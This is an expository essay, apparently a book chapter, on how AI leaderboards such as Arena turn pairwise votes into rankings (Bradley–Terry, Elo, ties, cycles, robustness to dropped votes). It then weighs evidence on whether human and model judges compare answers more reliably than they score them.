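With only two models, the one that wins more comparisons ranks higher. Huyen's fourth premise, that computing a ranking from preferences is hard, concerns larger groups. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of its comparisons and model B wins 50 percent. If A was compared only with weak models and B only with strong ones, B may still be the better model. A ranking method has to account for the strength of each model's opponents and rank models that have never been compared directly.

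### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual solution in 1952. Their model gives each competitor one strength that stays the same against every opponent. If A has a strength of 6 and B a strength of 3, the odds that A beats B are 6 to 3, or 2 to 1. If C has a strength of 1, B beats C with odds of 3 to 1, and A beats C with odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. The results of A against B and B against C are therefore enough to predict A against C, even if nobody has compared the two directly.

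Odds multiply along a chain like this one. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a model's score is the logarithm of its strength, and

log(P / (1 − P)) = score of A − score of B,

where P is the probability that A wins. This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of a task.

A computer estimates the scores from the votes by maximum likelihood. Any set of scores gives each vote a probability, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood. The computer searches for the scores that maximize it. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, the likelihood is P⁶⁰(1 − P)⁴⁰, where P is the probability that A beats B. It is highest when P is 0.6, so the two scores differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

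With three or more models, usually no set of scores reproduces every pair's results exactly. With the best-fitting scores, each model's predicted wins across all its opponents add up to its actual number of wins.

The votes determine only the differences between scores, because adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Someone has to set the overall level by convention. According to "Evaluation Methodology", Chapter 3 of Huyen's *AI Engineering*, Arena at one time did this by giving Llama-13b a score of 800.

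Arena also stretches the scale to match the one chess players use, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of D points gives a win probability of

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A 100-point lead means winning 64 percent of the time, a 200-point lead 76 percent, and a 400-point lead 91 percent.

### Ties

The Bradley–Terry formula allows only wins and losses, but users often declare a tie. In *Predictive Human Preference*, Huyen tested a ranking on 3,300 votes, 28 percent of which were ties.

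Suppose A wins 40 of 100 votes, B wins 20, and 40 are ties. When Arena adopted the model, it counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side. This gives A 60 wins to B's 40, a rating lead of 70 points. Discarding the ties gives A 40 wins to B's 20, a lead of 120 points.

Discarding a tie loses some evidence that the two models are close. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson proposed a third option, which is to treat a tie as a separate outcome with its own probability. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in part of its analysis of Arena's votes. In the example, Davidson's method would give A the same 120-point lead, along with a separate estimate of how often the two models tie.

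### Elo and the order of matches

When Arena launched in 2023, it ranked models with Elo, the rating system for chess players. Elo uses the same formula for the probability of winning but updates the ratings after every match:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and the expected result is the probability of winning. K sets how far one match can move a rating. According to the blog post *You don't know LMSYS*, Arena initially used a K of 4.

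Suppose A is rated 1,100 and B is rated 1,000, so A's expected result is 0.64. If A wins, it gains 4 × (1 − 0.64), or 1.4 points, and B loses the same amount. If B wins, 2.6 points move from A to B, because an upset is stronger evidence that the ratings are wrong.

The final ratings depend on the order of the matches. Suppose A and B both start at 1,000 and play 100 matches. A wins the first 50 and B wins the last 50. B finishes about 66 points ahead, which implies that it would win 59 percent of future matches, although each has won half. B's rating is well below A's when it starts winning, so its wins count as upsets and earn more points. If the order is reversed, A finishes about 66 points ahead.

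This makes sense in chess, where players improve or decline and recent matches are better evidence of their current strength. But as the researcher Roland Daynauth points out in the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), AI models don't change between releases and can play many matches at once. The order of their matches depends only on when users happened to vote. The blog post *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) describes how processing Arena's matches in reverse order shifted the ratings substantially.

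Arena first tried to fix this by shuffling the matches 1,000 times and combining the resulting ratings. In December 2023 it switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and gives the same scores whatever order the votes are in. The announcement, an update to *Chatbot Arena*, reports that the average ratings and rankings hardly changed. The main improvement was in the margins of error, which the shuffling method had made too wide.

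The new method assumes that a model stays the same. Companies can change a model they host without telling anyone, so Arena began to list dated versions of the same model separately.

### Five models and a cycle

Huyen uses an invented example to show why a ranking may not be obvious. Each pair of five models plays 1,000 matches. The table shows the percentage of matches that the model in each row won against the model in each column. The last column gives the resulting Bradley–Terry scores, in points above the lowest-ranked models.

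| Model | v. 1 | v. 2 | v. 3 | v. 4 | v. 5 | Total wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 90 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 1,550 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | – | 60 | 80 | 80 | 2,300 | 109 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | – | 70 | 10 | 1,800 | 37 |
| 4 | 85 | 20 | 30 | – | 20 | 1,550 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 80 | – | 2,800 | 186 |

Huyen calls a ranking correct if, in every pair, the higher-ranked model is more likely to win. This table has no correct ranking by that definition, because model 1 usually beats model 2, model 2 usually beats model 3, and model 3 usually beats model 1. Any order of these three puts at least one model above another that usually beats it.

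Bradley–Terry ranks model 5 first, then model 2, then model 3, with models 1 and 4 tied for last. When every pair plays the same number of matches, it always ranks models by total wins. Its scores give model 5 a 61 percent chance of beating model 2, but model 5 won only 20 percent of their matches. Models 1 and 4 receive equal scores, although model 4 won 85 percent of the matches between them.

A different order, 2-5-3-4-1, contradicts the results of only one pair, since it puts model 2 above model 1 even though model 1 usually wins. Huyen also proposes judging a ranking by how well it predicts future matches. If future matches followed the same percentages, always picking the higher-ranked model would be right in 70.5 percent of matches with this order, and in 61 percent with the Bradley–Terry order and a coin toss between models 1 and 4. Bradley–Terry does worse here because it fits scores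 to the whole record instead of choosing the order that predicts the most winners.

Someone choosing between models 2 and 5 would do better to ignore the ranking and look at their 1,000 matches against each other.

### How many votes a ranking needs

Huyen reports that Arena had 57 models and 244,000 comparisons in January 2024. Since 57 models make 1,596 pairs, each pair had about 153 comparisons on average. With 153 comparisons, the margin of error on a pair's win rate is about 8 percentage points, so a result of 55 to 45 could easily be due to chance.

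Ranking methods need less data if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The Bradley–Terry model makes the stronger assumption that the size of A's advantage over C also follows from the other two results. For Arena's 57 models, it therefore has to estimate only 56 score differences instead of 1,596 separate win rates. Each of the 57 had taken part in about 8,600 comparisons on average, all of which help to estimate its score.

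The evaluator can further reduce the number of votes needed by choosing pairs carefully. If model A beats model B 90 percent of the time, the next vote between them will probably be another win for A and will change their scores little. A vote between two evenly matched models gives almost three times as much information about the difference between their scores.

As Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues explain in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026), Arena's original design prioritized pairs of models whose votes would most reduce the uncertainty in the scores. To stop these pairs from dominating the result, it weighted each vote in inverse proportion to the pair's chance of being shown, so a vote on a pair three times as likely to appear counted a third as much. Arena now gives public models equal chances of being shown, which is simpler but uses more votes on pairs in which one model is clearly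 stronger.

An evaluator can also compare every model with one fixed reference, as Arena-Hard does. This requires only 56 pairs for 57 models, but it relies completely on transitivity because it never compares the other models with each other.

### Adding a model

Evaluators using absolute scoring can add a new model by scoring it on the test, which leaves the existing scores unchanged. In comparative evaluation, they have to compare the new model with existing ones, and the results can change the existing models' scores too.

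Huyen's table shows that adding a model can change which of the existing models ranks first. Suppose model 1 hasn't been released yet. Among the other four, model 2 has 2,200 wins and model 5 has 1,900, so model 2 ranks first. When model 1 is released, it beats model 2 in 90 percent of their matches and loses to model 5 in 90 percent. Model 5 moves into first place and model 1 ties for last, although no result between the older models has changed.

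The reversal happens because the cycle violates the Bradley–Terry assumptions. If those assumptions held exactly, a new model's results would only make the existing scores more precise.

Models that were on the site at different times can also be hard to compare. When Arena began to separate versions of GPT-4, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152. Users might have preferred the older version. But Arena had retired it in June, so it had never faced later models, and the site's users or their requests might also have changed. Arena brought the old version back to collect new votes, and after about 1,000 it was still doing well.

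A company with a private model can run a fixed test by itself, but to place the model on a comparative ranking, it has to collect its own comparisons or pay a leaderboard to collect them.

### Close scores at the top

Although a comparison has no top score to reach, as Huyen argues, models can still become so close that their votes barely separate them.

In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points on Arena's general ranking (1526 to 1522), which means that it would win 50.6 percent of their matches. Shrinking the margin of error to the size of that lead would take about 29,000 direct votes between the two, not counting ties. With that many votes, an evaluator would have about an even chance of detecting the lead. An 80 percent chance would require about 59,000. Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it.

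Votes against other models also help separate the top two, but less efficiently. If the top two were never compared directly, each would need roughly 58,000 votes against opponents of similar strength to reduce the margin of error on their difference to 4 points, whereas the leader had 4,273 votes at the time.

Scores were also close well below the top two. ifeng listed the tenth model at 1497 and the 28th at 1482. The best model would therefore win only 54 percent of matches against the tenth and 56 percent against the 28th. Older rankings had much larger gaps. In Huyen's analysis of Arena votes published in July 2023, the higher-scored model won 74.1 percent of matches without ties, and GPT-4, the leader, won 85.1 percent of its own.

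The models may differ more in capability than their close scores suggest. On Arena's ranking for front-end development (building the parts of websites that users see), first place had 1838 points and tenth had 1704 in the same week. A lead of that size means winning 68 percent of matches. Some of the models and settings differ between the two rankings, but the larger gap suggests that the kind of request matters, as does Arena's separate ranking for expert prompts. Comparison therefore needs sufficiently demanding tasks, just as an absolute test does.

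### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can also depend on a few unusual votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change which model came first.

Testing every set of votes that could be removed would take too long, since 57,477 Arena votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs alone. The method instead estimates how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models' scores. It then removes the most influential votes and recomputes the whole ranking. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, although it may miss some. Checking both first place and the top five in a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop.

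Removing two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, was enough to change the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. In those votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected losses like these have a large effect on a Bradley–Terry score. If a model has a 95 percent chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down about 19 times as strongly as a win pushes it up.

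| Source of the comparisons | Removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, votes by users | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Arena, judgments by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Arena's ranking for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, judgments by a language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
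| MT-Bench, judgments by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

These are the worst possible removals, and losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The top of the ranking is fragile mostly because the leaders were so close. Careless voters can't be the whole explanation, because the basketball results are also fragile and nobody voted on those. Margins of error don't fully protect against the problem. In some of the rankings, Huang and colleagues found a model that was alone in first place even after allowing for its margin of error, but lost that status when they removed a small share of the votes.

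MT-Bench is far more robust than the public rankings. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully written questions. The expert judges can't be the only reason, because MT-Bench is still much more robust when a language model does the judging. MT-Bench also covers only six models, and rankings are harder to overturn when the models' scores are further apart. Better questions can increase those gaps, but so can choosing models that differ more in strength.

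### New versions and their predecessors

The odds that a ranking implies for a particular pair of models can be wrong even with plenty of votes. Bakshi and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. They suspected that the Bradley–Terry model would fail for closely related models, such as two versions of GPT-4.

The reasoning comes from an old problem in the theory of choice. When two options are almost identical, people compare them on the few details that differ, so even a slightly better option can win most of the time. A choice between very different options depends more on taste. For example, if two plans for a trip to Lisbon are the same except that one includes a better hotel, most people will choose the plan with the better hotel. They will be more divided between a plan full of museums and one full of restaurants.

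The votes fit this prediction. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, won 64.7 percent of 7,797 non-tied votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. Their results against a shared set of other models implied only 60.3 percent.

Bakshi and colleagues measured the effect with a multiplier on the log-odds. If the multiplier is 1, the votes match the Bradley–Terry prediction. A multiplier above 1 means the better model wins more often than its score implies.

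| Relationship between the two models | Multiplier | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20–1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14–1.34 |
| Different generations from one company | 1.12 | 1.01–1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55 percent to 57 percent, and one of 70 percent to 76 percent. These figures leave out ties. Counting a tie as half a win, as Arena did, lowers the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A smaller set of votes from 2025 shows the same tendency, though less clearly for each individual relationship.

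Correcting for relationships between models hardly changes the ranking. No model moves by more than 8 points or three places, and no two related models swap places. About 89 percent of the votes compare unrelated models, and the Bradley–Terry model works well for those. When Bakshi and colleagues predicted unrelated models' results from their matches against shared opponents, the predicted and actual log-odds were almost exactly proportional, with a slope of 0.99.

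The votes also show little sign of cycles like the one in Huyen's table. Statistical models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than Bradley–Terry did. Huyen reasonably worries that human preferences may not be transitive, but on Arena any intransitivity seems to matter little for predicting votes across the whole user population.

The fourth premise therefore fits the details of a ranking better than its overall order. A laptop can calculate the ranking quickly, and reasonable changes to the method barely affect the broad order. It is much harder to tell which of two close models is better, or by how much a new version beats the old one. To measure that margin, a developer should compare the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes typically gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other models left an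 error of about 2.5 points, however many votes were collected.

### A lottery instead of a ranking

If the preferences form a cycle, an evaluator can use a maximal lottery instead of ranking the models. This method from voting theory gives each model a probability of selection, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities would win at least half its matches, on average, against any single opponent.

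For Huyen's five models, the lottery selects model 1 with probability 3/11 and models 2 and 5 with probability 4/11 each. Against model 2, for example, model 1 would win 90 percent of the time, model 2 itself 50 percent, and model 5 20 percent, so a model drawn by the lottery would win exactly 50 percent of the time on weighted average. Model 1 is tied for last in the Bradley–Terry ranking, but the lottery includes it because it is the only model that usually beats model 2.

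The lottery doesn't need one score per model or assume that preferences are transitive. But it doesn't rank the models it selects or measure how far behind the others are, so a buyer who needs one model may find it useless. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, also found that when voters disagree, the lottery can favour models that perform very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. They propose a more robust version that produces a stable set of top models instead of a ranking.

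Methods that use only pairwise win rates cannot detect some disagreements among users. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example with six models, A to F. In one population, 60 percent of users rank them from A to F and the other 40 percent rank them from F to A, so the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pair by 60 to 40. A second population has more varied tastes but exactly the same win rates, so Bradley–Terry gives both populations the same ranking. The top three, A, B and C, include every user's favourite in the second population, but they are the three models that 40 percent of the first population like least.

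To prevent this, Haghtalab and colleagues designed a ranking that limits how many users can prefer a model outside the top places to every model in them. It requires several comparisons from each user, because one vote per person, even from a million people, can't show which preferences the same person holds. The number of comparisons each user must make grows roughly in proportion to the number of top places the limit covers.

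## Whether comparing is more reliable than scoring

Collecting preferences and turning them into a ranking takes a lot of work. People do it mainly because they believe judges compare more reliably than they score. The argument has four steps.

1. Judges have no stable inner scale, so the same answer can get a 7 on Monday and an 8 on Tuesday.
2. A comparison doesn't need such a scale.
3. A comparison therefore contains less error than a mark.
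4. An evaluator therefore learns more by spending a budget on comparisons than by spending it on marks.

The argument can fail at the third step, because comparison may introduce errors of its own, such as position bias. It can also fail at the fourth, because a comparison leaves out the size of the gap between two answers. A comparison could therefore contain less error than a score and still give the evaluator less information.

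### Thurstone's fluctuating judge

The psychologist Louis Thurstone gave the idea a mathematical form in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). A judge who looks at the same piece of handwriting on different occasions perceives different degrees of excellence in it, which vary around a usual value. When comparing two pieces, the judge picks the one that looks better at that moment, and so sometimes picks the worse piece. How often the judge picks the better piece shows how far apart the two are in excellence.

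In the simplest version, the judge's impressions of all the pieces fluctuate independently and by the same amount. Then

distance = 1.41 × x,

where x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the share of wins (0 for 50 percent, 1 for 84 percent). The unit of distance is the typical fluctuation of one piece. If one piece wins 76 percent of the time, x is 0.71 and the two are one unit apart. The judge never gives a number, yet the wins and losses produce a scale. The Bradley–Terry model works the same way with a slightly different curve.

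Thurstone saw that the two impressions may not be independent. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both pieces, so the mood largely cancels out when the judge compares them. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, make the same point about strict and lenient examiners. If a strict examiner gives two essays 11 and 13 and a lenient one gives them 15 and 17, both prefer the second essay.

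Contrast has the opposite effect, exaggerating the difference between two pieces. When one looks unusually fine, the other can look worse than it would alone. Thurstone expected this effect to be slight for complex things such as handwriting. He also warned that applying his law to a group of judges is safe only if prejudices about particular features don't divide the group. Even consistent preferences may not be correct. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone points out that his proportions count similar judgments rather than correct ones, because qualities of this kind have no objective standard of correctness.

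### When comparing beats scoring

In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested the third step in seven experiments, each with 100 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Some of them, chosen at random, gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. The others saw the items in pairs and chose the one they thought had the larger value. To make the two groups' answers comparable, Shah and colleagues converted the first group's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive numbers was larger.

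| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Time to compare | Time to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
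| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so the error rates for those tasks measure how often people disagreed with each other. Comparing produced fewer errors in all seven experiments, but the advantage ranged from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances.

These experiments suggest that people don't compare two items by silently scoring each one. A comparison may therefore contain information that two separate marks don't, even though the marks also show which item scored higher.

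Fewer errors per judgment don't guarantee more accurate estimates of the true values. Shah and colleagues therefore estimated those values in three of the experiments, using the answers of five people at a time, and rescaled both sets of estimates to the same range. For distances, comparison roughly halved the squared error, from 0.330 to 0.168. For spelling mistakes, scoring was slightly better, with an error of 0.350 against 0.358 for comparison. Comparison ordered the items more accurately in all three experiments.

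Shah and colleagues also showed that comparison is more accurate if its noise is low enough relative to the noise in the marks. Their mathematical guarantee is very loose, since it applies only if the variance of the noise is at least 80 times smaller for comparison. With either method, doubling the number of judgments halves the squared error, and doubling the number of items doubles it, so collecting more data doesn't change which method is better. Shah and colleagues recommend a small pilot with items whose true values are known.

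Suppose two answers are almost equally good, and a judge's impressions of them vary independently, and by the same amount whether the judge scores or compares. Under Thurstone's model, about 157 comparisons measure the gap in quality as precisely as scoring each answer 100 times. The judge reads 314 answers when comparing and 200 when scoring, so scoring takes less reading for the same precision. Comparing becomes as precise as scoring for the same amount of reading if seeing the answers together removes about 36 percent of the variance in the difference between the judge's impressions, for instance because the same mood affects both.

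### Essays and translations

Schools and exam boards have for years graded essays by comparing them, a method called comparative judgement. Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays. Software chose the pairs adaptively, using earlier results to match essays of similar estimated quality. The resulting ranking had a reported reliability of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect.

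That figure is probably too high. In *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon show by simulation that adaptive pairing inflates the usual reliability statistic, which can exceed 0.8 even for random data. If all the essays are equally good and the judges toss a coin, adaptive pairing starts matching lucky winners with each other after a few rounds. The next winner then gets a higher estimated score for beating an apparently strong opponent, and the estimated scores spread out as if the essays really differed.

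According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), this finding led the company Digital Assess to make its pairing less adaptive, and led No More Marking, the largest platform for comparative judgement, to stop investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. Both gave up some of the efficiency that comes from choosing pairs well.

Researchers can also use split-halves reliability, which Kinnear, Jones and Davies list as the other common estimate in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*. To calculate it, researchers divide the judges into two groups, compute a separate scale from each group's comparisons, and measure how well the scales agree. The choice of statistic matters even without adaptive pairing. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma note in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* that the usual statistic can also be too high when judges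 have different ideas of quality, the kind of split that worried Thurstone.

Machine translation moved in the other direction, from comparing to scoring. WMT, a yearly competition between translation systems, used to have annotators rank up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst. Annotators often disagreed about the ranking, and a ranking couldn't show whether the translations were any good. In 2016 the organisers tried direct assessment, in which an annotator scores one translation at a time from 0 to 100, and adopted it as the main method the next year.

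To correct for strict and lenient annotators, the organisers measured each score as a distance from that annotator's own average. They also added deliberately damaged translations and dropped annotators who failed to mark them down. Later campaigns kept absolute scores but collected more evidence for them. Under error span annotation, which WMT adopted in 2024, annotators highlight the errors in a translation before giving it a score from 0 to 100.

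WMT's experience weakens the second step of the argument. Comparison does cancel out a judge's strictness, but so does subtracting the judge's average.

### One judge and unlimited tasks

For AI systems, the most detailed evidence comes from Anand, whose panel of nine model judges gave about 350,000 marks. Anand splits the variation in these marks by cause. Some systems are better overall, which is what the test should measure. Some tasks are harder and some judges are stricter, but this affects every system alike and doesn't change the ranking. A system may also do unusually well on particular tasks, and a judge may favor a particular system more than the other judges do, whatever the task.

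Reliability is then the share of the differences between systems' average marks that would reappear with other tasks and other judges. If each judge marks each answer once,

reliability = S / (S + T/n + J/m + E/(n × m)),

where n is the number of tasks and m the number of judges. S is the variance between systems, T the variance from systems doing better on particular tasks, J the variance from judges favouring particular systems, and E everything else.

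With one judge and an unlimited number of tasks, T/n and E/n shrink to zero, but J stays. The reliability therefore can't exceed

ceiling = S / (S + J).

Suppose a judge who likes short answers gives a terse system an extra 0.3 points on every task. Adding a thousand tasks would measure this bias more precisely but not remove it. Adding judges with other tastes would reduce it. If S is 4 and J is 1, reliability can reach 0.80 with one judge and 0.89 with two.

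Anand's panel included a deliberately weak judge, an old one, and a duplicate run through a different provider. The table shows the results for all nine judges and for the six current ones. The number of judges needed is based on 30 tasks and three marks per answer from each judge. A common standard for acceptable reliability is 0.8.

| Source of the tasks | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 | Ceiling, all nine | Judges needed for 0.8 |
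|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

Anand selected the tasks in the last set because systems' scores on them differed widely. A single current judge can be reliable enough on three of the four sets, given enough tasks.

Better instructions helped as much as better judges. The judges had given all these marks under the same general instructions, on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand then had eight of them mark MT-Bench answers using the test's own template, which has a scale from 1 to 10 and includes reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the same systems and tasks, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for 0.8 fell from 18 to 3.

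More tasks couldn't always make up for fewer judges. To reach a reliability of 0.75, an evaluator could use either two judges on 30 tasks or one judge on 77. Reaching 0.78 took either three judges or one judge on 209 tasks. One judge couldn't reach 0.80 with any number of tasks, because that is just above the ceiling for a single judge's reliability.

### Asking the judges to choose

Anand also had four judges compare answers from 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 tasks. The judges saw every pair twice in each order. Dropping incomplete data left 11 systems and 19 tasks. The ceiling was 0.986, and a single judge could reach about 0.93 with 24 tasks. The judges hardly differed in which systems they favoured when choosing a winner.

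This is the strongest evidence that model judges compare more reliably than they score, but it has limits. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the much newer GPT-5.4 mini, with win rates from 10 to 87 percent, and systems that far apart are easy to rank. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974, depending on which answer came first, but the lower bound for one of these estimates was 0.824. Anand argues that even this lower bound exceeds every ceiling for scoring. That is true for the nine-judge panel, but three of the four scoring ceilings for the six current judges are higher than 0.824.

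High reliability among very different systems is also weak evidence of reliability among similar ones. The variances Anand reports imply that one judge, even with unlimited tasks, would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points on the difference between two systems' win rates. If the systems' true win rates typically differed from their average by only 3 points, and the judges' tastes varied as much as before, one judge's reliability could not exceed about 0.45.

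Published improvements are often that small. Anand collected 53 gains in win rate reported in papers, and the median was 7 points. With one judge and the usual number of tasks in Arena-Hard (500) or AlpacaEval 2 (805), a difference had to be about 10 points to be distinguishable from noise. By that standard, 70 percent of the gains were too small to detect. With two judges, 51 percent were too small. These figures are rough because they assume that other people's tests were as noisy as Anand's own experiment. Scoring did no better, since all 17 improvements in MT-Bench scores that Anand found were smaller than a single judge could detect.

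Comparing systems also added an error that scoring them one at a time avoids. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, a bias larger than the median published gain. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Averaging over both orders removes this error, but in Anand's audit of papers that used judges to compare systems, only about 16 percent controlled for order.

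### Winners that should have been ties

Anand measured whether judges agree about systems. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured whether an irrelevant feature can change judges' verdicts, and found that it affected scoring much less than comparing.

One experiment used pairs of MT-Bench answers. For each judge, a language model rewrote the less preferred answer to sound more confident, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts and any mistakes unchanged. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35 percent of cases when choosing a winner, but in only 9 percent when scoring. All four judges, Llama and Qwen models of different sizes, showed this pattern.

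The two percentages aren't a pure measure of bias, because the rewriting may have made some answers clearer. Scoring also makes a ranking somewhat harder to reverse. An answer that trails by two points must gain more than two to overtake its rival, while a judge who was almost undecided in a direct comparison can switch after a slight change.

A second experiment avoids the first problem by using requests with three formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. In some pairs, both answers followed all the rules. The judges had instructions to consider only the rules, so the correct verdict was a tie. They gave equal scores to 85 to 93 percent of these pairs but declared a tie in only 2 to 7 percent when comparing. In other pairs, the more confident answer broke one of the rules. The judges often preferred that answer when comparing, but tended to mark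 it lower when scoring.

Judges can give inconsistent verdicts when neither answer is clearly better. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two AI judges picked winners between answers they had scored almost equally, and they saw each of 29 pairs 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the judge's own most common verdict on that pair. The inconsistency was concentrated in a minority of questions, and on the worst of them 56 percent of the verdicts differed from the most common one. Making the judges' output as predictable as possible reduced the average to 2.8 percent for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other.

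One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, also favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions. But it had generated some of the answers, so the result may partly reflect a bias toward its own answers.

These experiments don't show that scoring was more accurate. The two answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room at the top of the scale to separate them. A single score also had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the average gap between the answers. The scores may have shown no significant difference because the answers were equally good or because scoring missed a real difference.

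Judges of recorded speech behave similarly. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) played six AI judges the same recording at two volumes. All five judges that could compare recordings favoured the louder one, on average by 58 to 42 percent. The scores were much less consistent, and one judge that preferred the louder recording gave both the same score. Human listeners also favoured the louder recording, by 61 to 39 percent.

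### Seeing both answers without choosing

In pairwise evaluation, the judge normally sees a second answer and picks a winner instead of giving marks. Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025), in *MENLO*, added the second answer but kept the marks. They asked model judges to rate from 1 to 5 how well answers in 47 language varieties matched what a native speaker would write. The judges rated either one answer at a time or two side by side.

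Whitehouse and colleagues then used the marks to work out which answer each judge preferred, and checked whether people had preferred the same one. For GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 41.7 percent with separate marking to 59.2 percent with side-by-side marking. All eight judges improved, by 10 to 18 points. Adding three marked examples to the instructions for separate marking changed accuracy by at most 3 points. Seeing a second answer helped the judges more than the examples did, although that answer came without a mark.

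This suggests that much of the benefit of comparison comes from seeing both answers and doesn't require a forced choice. But the human annotators had also marked the answers side by side, so the experiment favoured judges that worked the same way.

Comparing two answers can also hide a judge's error. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the same requests and answers in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by up to about half a point between languages. The judges were most generous in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and strictest in English and several western European languages. Yet of two answers in the same language, they usually ranked the better one higher, often with accuracy above 90 percent.

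When ranking answers within one language, a shift that affects both answers cancels out, as Thurstone described, because it doesn't change which is better. But someone who uses the scores to filter out harmful answers needs a score to mean the same thing in every language. With a single pass mark, one judge accepted 23 percent of the answers in English and 67 percent in Ukrainian. Testing the judge only on pairs would not have revealed this difference.

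The remaining experiment found no significant difference between scoring and comparing in agreement with experts. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) tested 12 open models, with three kinds of instructions, on four qualities of replies to hate speech. They converted each model's scores into preferences and compared these with the preferences the same model stated directly. The p-value was 0.073 when the two replies answered the same message and 0.188 when they answered different ones.

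Scoring may have had an advantage, because the experts had only scored the replies, and Alali and colleagues derived the experts' preferences from those scores. It also had a disadvantage, because many models gave every reply the same score. When models did use the scale, their scores could agree with the experts clearly better than their direct choices did. On which of two replies to the same message was more coherent, the largest Qwen model's scores agreed with the experts at 0.35 and its direct choices at 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

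### How the results fit together

Suppose a judge's impression of one answer is 7.2 out of 10 and of another 7.4. If the judge gives whole marks, both get a 7. If the judge has to choose, the second answer wins. That choice may reflect a small difference in quality that was lost in rounding, or it may reflect something irrelevant, such as a more confident tone.

It is therefore better to call comparison more sensitive than scoring, rather than more accurate. Anand found that comparison separates systems well, and sensitivity helps there because small real differences add up over many tasks. Tripathi and colleagues removed or reversed the real differences and added an irrelevant one, so a judge's sensitivity could only make its judgments worse. Both results can hold for the same judge.

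Judges can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. A feature that all judges like, such as a confident tone, increases the measured difference between systems without making the judges disagree, so it can raise Anand's ceiling. Alali and colleagues found two models whose agreement with each other was 0.76 when choosing the more coherent reply, but whose agreement with the experts was no higher than 0.21. In another of Anand's experiments, on news summaries, using more tasks and judges raised the reliability of model scores from 0.71 to 0.96, but the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

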